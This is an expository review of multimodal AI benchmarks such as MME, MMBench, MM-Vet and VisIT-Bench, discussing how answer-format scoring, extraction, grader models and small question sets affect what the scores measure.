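If format errors hide correct answers, training a model to follow format instructions should raise its scores on tests of visual ability. Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) report such an experiment in *MM-IFEval-Pro*. They observed that the scoring programs of many general benchmarks depend on a required format, and that models lost marks for breaking it even when their content was right.

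Part of their training data made such requirements explicit. They took existing tasks whose answer is a bounding box and specified a layout for it, such as two corners in brackets or named fields. One program checked the layout, and another checked the overlap with the true box. For questions about charts, they specified where the number should appear, such as after "Answer:", and how many decimal places to give. Separate programs checked the form and the value. The model then trained by reinforcement learning on these and other constraints, with a reward equal to the share of constraints it met.

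After training, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, rose from 62.55 to 64.00. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gains partly to better answer extraction, which they argue let the benchmarks measure the model's existing ability more accurately. The changes across all nine benchmarks, in points, are more mixed.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
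| MMMU | +1.45 | +1.00 |
| MMMU-Pro, a harder version | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | +0.40 | −1.00 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | +1.41 | −1.41 |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| MMBench, English | −0.08 | +0.18 |
| MMBench, Chinese | +0.34 | +0.26 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| Average | +0.33 | −0.21 |

Some of the flat results fit the extraction explanation. MMBench already uses a language model to extract the chosen option from free-form replies, so better formatting should change little there. The mathematics results are harder to reconcile with that explanation. All three mathematics benchmarks require extracting a final answer from a long reply, yet Qwen3-VL gained on two and lost on the third. InternVL3.5 lost on all three, although the training had made it much better at meeting constraints.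 According to the paper's text, InternVL3.5 gained on both science and document tasks, but its average fell.

InternVL3.5 may have had few format errors to fix. In Kisel and colleagues' test, a larger version almost never gave an answer outside the list, while a larger Qwen3-VL did so about 10% of the time. But Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B, the model in this experiment, followed a simple format instruction nearly perfectly. The rise of 1.45 points could well be due to chance, since it amounts to 13 questions if the researchers used MMMU's standard validation set of 900. The training also rewarded correct numbers and well-placed boxes, so it might have improved the content of the answers.

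Better extraction is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the MMMU gain, but the evidence is weak. A direct test would count unreadable replies before and after training, and the main results do not include that count.

### What a matched score mixes together

Matching costs almost nothing and gives the same answers the same score every time, so two laboratories can compare results years apart. Judge models are less stable. Kisel and colleagues ran GPT-4o 31 times on the same photographs with its randomness set to zero, and its accuracy still varied slightly. Matching also doesn't favor long or polished replies. The original *VQA* paper gave short answers as a reason why automatic scoring was practical, and matching works well for a question such as "How many bananas are there?" Strict matching is also fair when the instruction states the required form and the reference follows it,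 because someone who feeds a model's reply into other software needs the exact format.

The difficulty is in interpreting the score. Let *c* be the share of answers with the right content, *m* the share of those that the program misses, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

score = *c*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *c*)*f*

Suppose the scoring program never accepts a wrong answer. A model that answers correctly 90% of the time, but in a style that makes the program reject a fifth of its correct answers, scores 72%. A model that answers correctly 75% of the time and has only 2% of its correct answers rejected scores 73.5%. The second model ranks higher although it understands the pictures less well.

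Visual ability mainly affects *c*. The missed share depends on the model's habits, the number of reference answers and the design of the parser. It reflects instruction adherence only when the instruction specified the form that the program requires. Otherwise, the model loses marks for not using a form it was never asked for. An answer with the right content still counts towards the score if it breaks a constraint that the program doesn't check.

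The usual way to reduce missed answers is to offer a few options. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) did this with about a million four-choice questions, partly to avoid ambiguity, and each question specified the level of detail required. Kisel and colleagues got no replies outside the list when they offered four options, but the score depended on which wrong options they used. GPT-4o chose correctly 99.62% of the time when the wrong options were random and 90.66% when they were classes that a good classifier tends to confuse with the right one. It scored 74.69% on the same photographs when choosing from all 1,000 classes.

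## Benchmarks of perceptual and cognitive skills

In 2023, several groups built benchmarks that limited how a model could answer but covered several tasks instead of one. These skill benchmarks divide ability into named skills, such as counting, reading text or commonsense reasoning, and score each skill on its own set of questions. Separate scores can show developers that a model counts well but misjudges positions, so they know what to work on. A single overall accuracy figure would not show this. Skill benchmarks are attractive for testing instruction following because the request changes from one item to the next.

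Three benchmarks from 2023 set the pattern, and they differ mainly in the answers they accept. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses yes/no questions, *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses multiple choice, and *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) accepts open text. SEED-Bench, also from 2023, has about 19,000 multiple-choice questions. The MMBench figures below are for its revised 2024 version.

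| | MME | MMBench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,374 | 3,217 | 218 |
| Skills | 14 subtasks | 20 abilities | Six abilities in 16 combinations |
| Answer | Yes or no | One of two to four options | Open text |
| Marking | A program | A program, with GPT-4 for replies it can't read | GPT-4 |

### Paired questions in MME

Ten of MME's subtasks test perception. Four of these cover the presence, number, position and colour of objects. Five cover recognising film posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks, and the last covers reading text. The four cognition subtasks are commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, translation from Chinese to English, and reasoning about computer code.

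Fu and colleagues wrote all the questions by hand, even for pictures from public datasets such as COCO, so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. Every image has two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The two often differ by a single word. For a photograph of a down jacket, the questions might be whether it is suitable for cold weather and whether it is suitable for hot weather. Both end with "Please answer yes or no."

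The benchmark has two measures. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, and accuracy+ is the share of images for which it answers both questions correctly. Adding the two percentages gives a subtask score out of 200, so the maximum is 2,000 for perception and 800 for cognition. Some simple strategies would score as follows:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Accuracy+ | Subtask score |
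|---|---|---|---|
| Say "yes" every time | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| Choose "yes" or "no" from the image alone | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| Guess each answer at random | 50% | 25% | 75 |
| Describe the image every time | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The second row shows a model that ignores the instruction and has yes/no answers built in, so it always gets exactly one of the two questions right. It matches a random guesser on accuracy but scores lower on accuracy+. Because the paired questions are so similar, a model must read more than the question type to do well.

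The early model PandaGPT scored exactly 50% and 0% on counting, position, colour and reading text. If all its replies were valid, it must have given the same answer to both questions about every image. Fu and colleagues attribute this pattern to models that keep saying "yes", even about absent objects. Ignoring the questions could produce the same scores, but PandaGPT scored 72.50% and 45.50% on scenes, so it did make some use of the wording there.

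### The case for a fixed reply, and its cost

Fu and colleagues gave every model the same short instructions so that the comparison would be fair and not depend on who had written the best prompt. They argued that a good model should handle simple, everyday wording. They also wanted to avoid having people or GPT grade open answers, which they considered inaccurate and subjective. They had tried multiple-choice questions but found that the format might be too complex for the models of the time to follow.

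These are good reasons if the aim is to measure visual ability. But MME then has only one constraint, the same for all 2,374 questions, and it is easy to follow because the questions already invite a yes or a no. A model that could produce only those two words could score the full 2,800, even though it could not write a caption, answer in Spanish or keep to a word limit. The format also simplifies the tasks. In the translation subtask, for example, a model only has to accept or reject a proposed translation, not write one.

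Some models did not follow even the instruction to answer yes or no. Fu and colleagues list failure to follow instructions first among four common problems, and give an example of a model that made a statement instead. They mark a reply as wrong if it does not begin with "yes" or "no". They don't report how often replies broke this rule, but some scores are too low for wrong guesses to explain. MiniGPT-4 scored 0% on both measures in translation. If it had guessed at random, the chance of getting all 40 questions wrong would have been less than one in a trillion, so most of its replies were probably in the wrong form. The same may be true of Lynx, which got 17.50% of the arithmetic questions right.

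GPT-4V also scored zero on the celebrities subtask, but this was because it refused to answer questions about real people. It came tenth in perception overall, and would have come second if it had matched the best celebrities score. A zero on MME can therefore mean that a model ignored the required format or that it refused to answer, and these call for different responses from a developer.

In *MME-Survey*, written a year later, Fu and colleagues from the MME, MMBench and LLaVA teams acknowledge another drawback: marking only the final yes/no or multiple-choice answer leaves out the reasoning behind it. MME itself includes a case in which a model got the arithmetic right but gave the wrong final answer.

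### Rotated options in MMBench

MMBench divides ability into perception and reasoning, splits these into six groups, and splits those groups into 20 abilities, with at least 125 questions for each ability. Student volunteers collected the questions, more than 80% of them from the internet.

A model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck, or because it favours a particular letter. Liu and colleagues therefore ask each question as many times as it has options, moving the options along one place each time. The model gets credit only if it is right every time. In their example, a picture shows four apples, and the correct answer, "4", appears as option A, then D, then C, then B. The model answers B instead of C in the third version, so it fails the question despite getting the other three right.

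For a model that makes a new random guess each time, the chances with four options are:

- without rotation: 1/4, or 25%
- with rotation: (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.4%

Some questions have fewer options, so the chance of guessing correctly in every rotation is higher, at 1/27 for three options and 1/4 for two. A model that always answers "A" gets 25% on four-option questions without rotation if the correct answers are evenly spread. With rotation it gets zero, because the correct option is labelled A only once. But a model that guesses "4" and keeps choosing it whatever its letter still has a 25% chance of being right. Rotation removes the benefit of favouring a letter, but it can't show that a consistent answer came from looking at the picture.

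The effect on some models was large. OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6% on the part of the benchmark with public answers, while GPT-4V fell from 85.1% to 74.3%. OpenFlamingo's mistakes, like "LEMON" in the banana example, were in content rather than format, since it had produced a readable option letter more than 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues use it as an example of how following instructions and understanding images need not go together.

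### Extracting an answer from free text

Many models answered in words instead of giving a letter. To avoid marking these replies wrong, Liu and colleagues extract the answer in two steps:

1. A program looks for an option letter in the reply. If it finds one, that is the answer.
2. If it doesn't, GPT-4 receives the question, the options and the reply, and returns the letter of the option that matches best. If the reply is very different from every option, GPT-4 returns "Z".

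To check the second step, volunteers read about 420 replies that the program could not interpret. GPT-4 chose the same option as the volunteers in 91.5% of cases. The results below are from a single pass, without rotation.

| Model | Replies the program could read | Accuracy from those replies alone | Accuracy with GPT-4's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM-6B | 64.8% | 39.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 77.4% | 64.5% | 79.5% |
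| MiniGPT4-7B | 85.7% | 47.9% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4V | 91.8% | 81.5% | 85.1% |
| MiniCPM-V | 95.2% | 70.9% | 75.4% |

Using GPT-4 to extract answers changes the rankings as well as the scores, moving Qwen-VL-Plus from below MiniCPM-V to above it. Like mapping off-list answers to the nearest ImageNet class, extraction measures visual ability better but removes most of the penalty for ignoring the format. Liu and colleagues treat the share of readable replies as a measure of instruction following, although it covers only whether a model follows the answer format.

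Extraction can also undo some of the protection that rotation gives. A model that ignores the instruction and always describes the picture might write "There are four apples on a table" each time. GPT-4 can match that sentence to "4" wherever the option appears, so the model passes every rotation. This works only if the description happens to include the fact that the question asks about. Still, with only one question per picture, such a model could score as high as 100%, whereas MME's paired questions limit it to 50%.

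GPT-4V's refusals matter less on MMBench than on MME. The model declined to answer in 1.8% of passes, and about three quarters of the questions it refused were about celebrities. If it had answered all the refused questions correctly, its score on the test set would have risen from 74.3% to 76.2%.

### Open answers and combined abilities in MM-Vet

Many everyday requests need several abilities at once. Yu and colleagues therefore labelled each MM-Vet question with the abilities it requires, from a list of six: recognition, knowledge, reading text, spatial awareness, language generation and mathematics. One question shows three children at a blackboard and asks what the girl on the right will write. To answer "14", the model has to recognise the children, find the girl on the right, read the sum and work it out.

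Open answers need a more flexible grader, so GPT-4 scores each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, but not the picture. Its prompt contains seven worked examples. In one, the reference requires both solutions to an equation, −1 and −5, and a reply with only −1 gets 0.5. Two others show a partly correct explanation of a joke, scored 0.4, and a fully correct one, scored 1.0. A model's score for an ability is its average over the questions that need that ability. Because GPT-4's grades varied even with its randomness set to zero, the researchers ran the grader five times and averaged the results.

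Yu and colleagues tested the grader by comparing its scores with human scores on 138 questions that had objective answers. GPT-4's scores differed from the human ones by 0.042 on average, compared with 0.137 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.273 for keyword matching and 0.316 for the largest LLaMA-2 model. This supports using GPT-4 to grade short factual answers. But all the replies came from one system, and the comparison left out questions without objective answers, which require the most judgement to grade.

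MM-Vet's questions are closer to the requests people make than those in the other two benchmarks, and a few contain real constraints. One shows a table of underground railways in six cities and asks for a summary of the main features, with comparisons, in at least 150 words. However, the grader gives a "correctness score" by comparing the reply with the reference answer. The word limit appears in the question it receives, but nothing in its instructions or worked examples tells it to check one. An accurate 90-word summary may or may not lose marks for leaving things out.

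The researchers also told GPT-4V to give "a short and concise response" to every question, which conflicts with a minimum of 150 words. GPT-4V scored 89.0% on the combination of abilities that includes the railway question. That score doesn't show which length instruction it followed, if either.

### Whether "cognition" names a skill

In MME, perception means recognising things such as an object's colour or position, and cognition means combining what the model perceives with its stored knowledge to work out a more complex answer. Not all the subtasks fit this division. Fu and colleagues put naming an actor or a painting under perception, although they say these subtasks mainly test stored knowledge.

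The results give little support for a single cognitive ability either. Qwen-VL-Chat tied for the best translation score, 147.5 out of 200, but scored 40 on arithmetic and 42.5 on code, both below the 75 expected from random guessing. GPT-4V scored 170 on code but only 75 on translation. Each of these three subtasks has only 20 images, so luck could explain some of the differences. "Cognition" is best understood as a heading for four tasks that need more than recognition, so a high cognition score doesn't imply that a model can reason about pictures in general.

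Similar doubts apply to the finer divisions. If two skills are separate, some models should be good at one and poor at the other. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing how models ranked on each of MMBench's abilities. Among the 50 weakest models, most pairs of abilities had correlations above 0.6, so a model that was better at one tended to be better at the others. Among the 50 strongest, the correlations were clearly lower. Celebrity recognition correlated weakly with the other abilities, while recognising the emotion of an image and recognising social relationships were strongly correlated.

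Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak models improve at all skills together, whereas strong ones have more distinct profiles. That is plausible, but correlations also fall when models have similar scores, because small chance differences then change their ranking, so the low correlations among strong models are only weak evidence that the skills are separate. There is better evidence that many of the 20 scores are redundant, since they correlate highly among weak models. Some overlap is built into MM-Vet, where a question about a joke can count towards recognition, knowledge and language generation, so a model that misses the joke loses marks on all three.

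Another approach is to infer the underlying skills from test results. Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, trained four models on each of 23 tasks in turn and tested them on 29. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables behind many scores. One general factor dominated the captioning and question-answering tasks. After removing its influence, they found six more. Some resembled familiar skills, such as spatial reasoning, and two separated reading text from deeper reasoning. But another two mainly separated written-answer questions from multiple-choice versions.

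Answer length also had a strong effect. Tiong and colleagues used a scale on which 0 means no change from the untrained model and 1 is the gain from the best training task. On tests with answers of one to three words, training on other tasks with similarly short answers had almost no effect on average (−0.03), while training on tasks with answers of more than 40 words gave −0.90. The models probably learned to write long answers and then lost marks for them under exact-match scoring. These were small models from 2023, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. Still, the result shows that a score named for a visual skill can partly measure whether a model answers in the expected form.

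MME, MMBench and MM-Vet list 40 subtasks and abilities between them, and none is instruction following. Research on text-only models suggests that instruction following may be more distinct than many of the skills they do list. *BenchScope* (2026) analyses 4,576 models on six benchmarks and estimates that the six scores carry only about 1.7 independent signals. Two tests of knowledge and reasoning, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96. IFEval, a test of instruction following, had the weakest correlations with the others and added the most independent information. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), another factor analysis, finds eight skills, one of which combines instruction following with text generation. Neither result shows that instruction following is also distinct when the input includes an image, but both are a reason to test it separately.

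### Scores and use in 2026

Researchers still use MME and MMBench regularly, often to show that a new method has not damaged a model's general ability. Small open models now score well above the best MME results of 2023. The 2026 figures come from *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (Hong, Yoon and Hwang, 2026).

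| Model | MME total out of 2,800 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 1,927 | Fu and colleagues |
| WeMM, the best in the original paper | 2,067 | Fu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2,020 | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2,369 | Yang and colleagues |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 2,379 | Yang and colleagues |
| InternVL3-8B | 2,415 | Hong and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2,448 | Hong and colleagues |

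The best of these scores is 87% of the maximum, so MME is not completely saturated even for small models. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and would presumably score higher, unless they refused to identify celebrities. But the benchmark no longer separates good models reliably. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher than the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, though the two scores come from different papers. Small differences can also depend on a few replies. In a subtask with 20 images, correcting one reply can add 7.5 points, 2.5 for accuracy and 5 for accuracy+.

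Yang and colleagues nevertheless report MME gains of 10 to 41 points as improvements. Their method runs some of a model's layers a second time, choosing those that attend most to the image. It raised InternVL3.5-14B's score by 10.2 points, which two corrected replies could account for. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 40.5 points, but it gained 47.8 with randomly chosen layers. Choosing layers by attention did better than choosing at random on InternVL3.5-14B and Qwen3-VL-2B, but only by about 4 and 10 points. The extra computation may well help, but these results are too mixed to show that the choice of layers matters.

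MMBench is in a similar position. The best model in the 2024 revision scored 78.1%, while three of the small models that Hong and colleagues compare scored between 82.9% and 83.5%. When scores are this close, adding similar questions would do little to improve broad rankings. Zhang and colleagues found that at least half the questions in most multimodal benchmarks were unnecessary for ranking models, although predicting a model's exact score required over 90% of them.

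*MM-Vet v2* (2024) is a harder successor to MM-Vet, with more questions and a seventh ability to test, understanding sequences that mix images and text. When the benchmark was released, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, 71.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 71.0%.

Models with similar scores on a skill benchmark can differ widely in how well they follow instructions. Hong and colleagues reported that LLaDA-V scored half a point below InternVL3 on MMBench but 16 points below it on MIA-Bench, which tests whether responses meet explicit constraints.

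## Question sets written by people

Skill benchmarks start with a list of abilities and add questions that require them. Some researchers have instead started with requests that somebody might make about a picture, such as for a recipe or a poem, and let the model answer in its own words. This allows for requests that fit no named skill, and for failures that a yes/no question rules out, such as describing a picture when the user wanted a poem about it.

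### OwlEval's 82 questions

*mPLUG-Owl* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced OwlEval, an early question set written by people, to test the team's model, also called mPLUG-Owl. OwlEval has 82 questions about 50 images, covering photographs, flowcharts, creative writing and follow-up questions in a conversation. The team graded every answer by hand, from A (best) to D. mPLUG-Owl earned an A or B on 66 questions, and MiniGPT-4, the best of the other models, did so on 54.

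On OwlEval, mPLUG-Owl scored 80% and the model it was compared with scored 66%. Treating the two sets of grades as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 1 to 28 percentage points. mPLUG-Owl was therefore probably better on questions like these, but its advantage could be slight or large. OwlEval has too few questions of each type to compare the models on, say, flowcharts.

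The choice of images is a bigger problem. The team collected only four and took the other 46 from work on GPT-4, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and a fourth system. Researchers tend to pick such images to show off what a model can do, so the set is a poor sample of what people ask about. The graders had also built one of the models they were grading.

### From instruction to reference in VisIT-Bench

Bitton and colleagues planned their set more deliberately, drawing up a "wish-list" of 70 instruction families, or kinds of request that a good multimodal model should handle. Forty-five were new, including gardening tips, home renovation and hazard identification. They rewrote the other 25 from existing datasets, including VQA, as requests to a chatbot. Ten of the rewritten families involve several images. The benchmark has 592 queries, an average of about 8.5 per family.

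Crowd workers, paid $18 an hour, did most of the writing. The jeep with life advice on its spare-wheel cover shows what each query contains and how the team produced it:

1. **Instruction.** For a new family, a worker sees one example, finds an openly licensed picture and writes another instruction of the same kind. For the jeep, it was the request for a country song title.
2. **Instruction-conditioned caption.** A worker describes the picture in enough detail for somebody who can't see it to carry out the instruction. The jeep's caption copies out the advice, which starts "Quit your Job, Buy a Ticket, Get a Tan".
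3. **Candidate reference.** GPT-4 receives the caption and the instruction, but not the picture. It proposed "Tan Lines & Ticket Stubs: A Love Story Unbound" and added a sentence about the song.
4. **Verification.** A worker checks GPT-4's answer. If it is wrong, the team drops the whole query.

The last step gives clean references, but it also makes the benchmark easier than the wish-list. It removed 8.5% of the single-image candidates and 37% of those with several images, including a question about a chess position that GPT-4 got wrong. The remaining queries are those that a text-only model of 2023 could handle once a person had described the picture.

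Accepting GPT-4's answer as the reference for the jeep is also a little lenient. The user asked for a title, and GPT-4 added an explanation because the prompt allowed it. The addition would matter little in a chat, but a strict test of instruction adherence would need a rule for whether the extra sentence counts as a fault.

### What a general caption leaves out

Writing a caption specific to each instruction is slow, but in Bitton and colleagues' caption experiment, GPT-4's success rate fell from 91% to 31% when it had to rely on BLIP-2's general captions. The comparison is not quite exact, because the 91% appears to be the share of all single-image candidates that passed verification, while the 31% comes from a set of 150 queries. But the sampling error on the 31% is only about seven points either way, too small to explain a 60-point gap.

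The result suggests that a good captioning score is weak evidence of useful answers, because general captions often leave out what people want to know. A caption saying only that a jeep is parked on a street could score well on CIDEr, but neither a person nor a language model could write the song title from it.

Separating the effect of BLIP-2's weaker descriptions from that of not seeing the instruction would have required a third condition, with careful captions written by people who had not seen the instruction. The 91% is also inflated, because some captions come close to answering the question. For an instruction about the colours of some sweets, the worker listed the exact colours, which left little for GPT-4 to infer.

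### Human preferences in 2023

Bitton and colleagues then drew 1,000 random combinations of a query and two answers. Five workers judged each combination and chose the better answer, with no ties allowed. In some combinations, one of the answers was the verified reference.

| Model | Preferred to the reference | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 27.4% | 259 |
| LLaVA | 26.2% | 244 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 15.0% | 214 |
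| MiniGPT-4 | 14.7% | 299 |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4% | 194 |
| PandaGPT | 10.5% | 229 |

In 2023, the best of the six models lost nearly three times out of four to answers from a system that had never seen the picture. Developers have long since replaced all six.

The order at the top is uncertain. With five votes per comparison, 259 ratings represent about 52 comparisons. If the five voters always agreed, the margin of error on 27.4% would be about 12 points, and if their votes were unrelated, it would be about 5. Either way, the top two are tied, and an overall ranking based on every comparison puts LLaVA first. MiniGPT-4 had finished ahead of LLaVA in OwlEval. The versions may have differed, but the reversal is a reason not to rely on a set of 82 questions.

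The workers were told to judge accuracy, helpfulness and detail, so their votes measure general quality. The benchmark's automatic grader, also based on GPT-4, likewise gives one overall verdict.

### TouchStone and tests by model developers

*TouchStone* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 908 questions covering 27 kinds of task, including writing emails, poems and advertisements. Annotators wrote a detailed description of each image. GPT-4 uses the description to write a reference answer, then scores it and the tested model's answer together, twice, with their order swapped the second time. GPT-4's verdicts matched the human majority in 72.2% of cases, while individual people agreed with each other in 78.4%.

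TouchStone's most telling result is that MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and PandaGPT tended to describe the picture when asked for a poem or a story. Those descriptions would have scored well on a captioning dataset, and the problem would not have shown up in multiple-choice questions. But only about 67 of TouchStone's questions (7.4%) ask for creative writing, so most of the total score comes from recognition and comprehension.

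When each picture has only one instruction, a model that ignores the instructions could in theory still score 100%. But it would have to guess each request from the picture alone, such as guessing from a photograph of a jeep that the user wanted a song title. A high score on varied, open-ended requests is therefore good evidence that a model reads the instruction.

Qwen-VL had the best TouchStone score, and several people worked on both the model and the benchmark. As with OwlEval, developers naturally think of requests that they have prepared their model for, so the benchmark can favor their model without anyone cheating. *Vibe-Eval* (2024) has 269 open prompts with reference answers written by people. Its developers chose 100 of the prompts because their own model, Reka Core, had answered them wrongly, which puts that model at a disadvantage. But Reka Core is also the official grader, so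 the benchmark may still favor it somewhat.

### Questions from real users

Researchers can collect real requests instead of inventing them. In *WildVision*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) set up an online arena like the one in *LVLM-eHub*, where visitors ask about their own pictures and vote between answers from two anonymous models. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) gathered a larger collection from Chatbot Arena, a similar site, between February and September 2024. Each team also selected 500 prompts for a quick offline test, in which GPT-4o compares each new model's answers with those of one fixed model to rank the models.

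| | WildVision | VisionArena |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Over 20,000 | 230,000 |
| Human votes | 8,076 | About 30,000 |
| Models | 22 | 45 |
| Fixed model in the offline test | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The last row comes from Chou and colleagues, who compared both offline tests with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 16 models. WildVision's test does better, at 0.94, when compared with the ranking from WildVision's own site. Each test best predicts the votes of the visitors who supplied its prompts, so "real users" differ between the two sites.

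Some of these requests contain constraints that benchmark authors might not think of. One WildVision user uploaded a sudoku and asked for the first row as text, with a space between cells and 0 for each empty cell. The correct answer is 0 6 8 4 0 2 1 0 0. GPT-4V wrote 6 8 4 2 1 0 0 0 0, which has the right digits but puts all the zeros at the end. Gemini Pro Vision gave nine digits with no zeros, and LLaVA gave twelve digits. All three were wrong, but only GPT-4V's answer has the requested form, a difference that a vote for the best answer would not record.

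Voters also tend to favor longer answers. Chou and colleagues estimated how much a longer answer raises the chance of winning, after controlling for the strength of the models. The effect was 0.46 for captioning and 0.19 for homework problems. Their sensible explanation is that most models can describe a picture adequately, so voters choose on style. This makes votes a weaker test of instruction adherence, since a model can gain votes by writing more than the user wanted.

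### Imagined and logged requests

The requests in user logs differ from the tasks researchers chose to test. Most VisionArena requests required reading text in the image, and many involved homework, diagrams or code. VisIT-Bench has families for tangrams and paper folding, but none for coding or translation. Its families are also roughly equal in size, so identifying a chemical counts about as much as reading a sign.

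In *From Images to Tasks*, Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) analysed 42,617 Microsoft Copilot conversations from 2024 in which users had uploaded images, and checked the results on 23,413 ChatGPT conversations. About 74% of the Copilot conversations needed more than one capability, most often knowledge together with writing. The team then compared these demands with 253 benchmarks, which focused on perception and on reasoning towards fixed answers, and tested the production of text, code and data less.

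That supports the case for open answers, with some reservations. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of up to 50 words and never saw the images, and a small language model assigned the labels. They checked samples of 200 against human labels and full conversations, and report close agreement. But summaries this short are likely to omit constraints such as "in two sentences", so the study is better evidence of which tasks people set than of the conditions they attach.

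Logs have their own bias. Even on one site, people who chose a single model to chat with asked more about homework and diagrams, while those comparing two anonymous models asked for more captions, jokes and stories. Chou and colleagues suspect that the first group wanted free help with daily work. They also acknowledge that the logs underrepresent medical questions and help for people with impaired vision. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, includes a participant who wanted to know the "type of salad and expiration date". A wrong date could do more harm than a badly explained joke, but a sample from a general chat site would contain few such requests.

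Authors can include rare requests on purpose, as Bitton and colleagues did with hazards and wheelchair access, so their lists are better for making sure that a particular need is tested. A service's log is a better guide to how its typical user would fare. An average over either kind of set is not the success rate for everything people ask.

### How precise a small set can be

Most of these sets have between 60 and 600 questions or so. The usual way to work out the uncertainty of a score is to treat each question as an independent draw. If a model gets a share *p* of *N* questions right, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

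*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

The usual formula for a benchmark score's confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which works well for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of different sizes and found that the formula gives intervals that are too narrow when the benchmark is small. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that avoids these faults, or a simple Bayesian interval.

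The table gives Wilson intervals for a model that gets 70% of its answers right. The last column shows how far apart two scores near 70% must be before the 95% interval for their difference excludes zero, assuming the two models' results are independent.

| Questions | 95% interval for a score of 70% | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57% to 80% | 16 points |
| 150 | 62% to 77% | 10 points |
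| 300 | 65% to 75% | 7 points |
| 600 | 66% to 74% | 5 points |

A set of 60 questions is large enough to separate a good model from a bad one but too small to rank two good ones. Halving the width of the confidence interval around a score takes about four times as many questions. When both models answer the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question, which usually lets them detect a smaller difference. Questions that share an image make differences harder to detect. A model is likely to get two questions about one blurred photograph both right or both wrong, so they provide less information than two questions about different photographs.

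Scores for parts of a benchmark are much less reliable than the overall score. If a model answers seven of the ten queries in an instruction family correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 40% to 89%. Bitton and colleagues report that no model was best or worst in every instruction family. With so few queries in each family, this would probably happen even if one model were better at everything.

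### Cost, leakage and loose success

The obvious remedy is to write more questions, but good ones are expensive. In an extreme case, Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million. Questions about images cost far less, but each VisIT-Bench query still needed a writer, a caption and a check, and people must rate each new model's answers unless the grading is automated. Arenas pay to run the models and in return get questions and votes from users for free.

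Published questions can also leak into training data. Most of OwlEval's images had already appeared in other papers. Bitton and colleagues let anyone download the images and instructions but withhold the full test set, and score models on submission. This protects the reference answers, though a developer could still train on its own answers to the instructions. Lu and colleagues started a hidden test set and planned to keep changing it. Its preview had only 50 samples, so a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

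Training on similar requests can raise a model's score even when no test questions leak into the training data. Chou and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 model on 100,000 VisionArena conversations and compared it with Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Their model scored higher on WildVision's offline test (56.9 against 47.2) but lower on the college-level questions of MMMU (43.0 against 50.7). They found no sign of leaked test questions. The model had probably learned how visitors to such sites phrase their requests and what sort of answer they like, which is a real improvement for those visitors but not evidence of better vision.

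The hardest problem is defining success. Two careful people could disagree about whether a song title is catchy, and they can vote for the answer they prefer without saying which part of the instruction decided their choice. One remedy is to write the requirements into the request, as in MIA-Bench, which is also written by hand. Another is to give each request a checklist of what a good answer should contain.

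### Hand-written sets in 2026

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) introduces HAERAE-Vision, which grades answers against checklists. Its 653 questions were selected from 86,052 on Korean online forums, and each has a picture and up to five criteria for a good answer. A judge model marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met. In one question, a user whose dog tore off a strip of skirting board asks where to buy more. The checklist requires the answer to use the right name for it and to recommend searching for that name and buying online. Checklists make the grading more consistent, but a reply that sent the user to a local hardware shop might lose marks even though it did what the user asked.

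Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) also wrote the 2,000 questions in *WorldBench* by hand, using a deliberately wide range of pictures, from crabs to shopping-cart pages. Every question has four options, so the benchmark tests visual reasoning without the open answers that set VisIT-Bench apart.

| Benchmark | Best model tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| HAERAE-Vision, January 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% |
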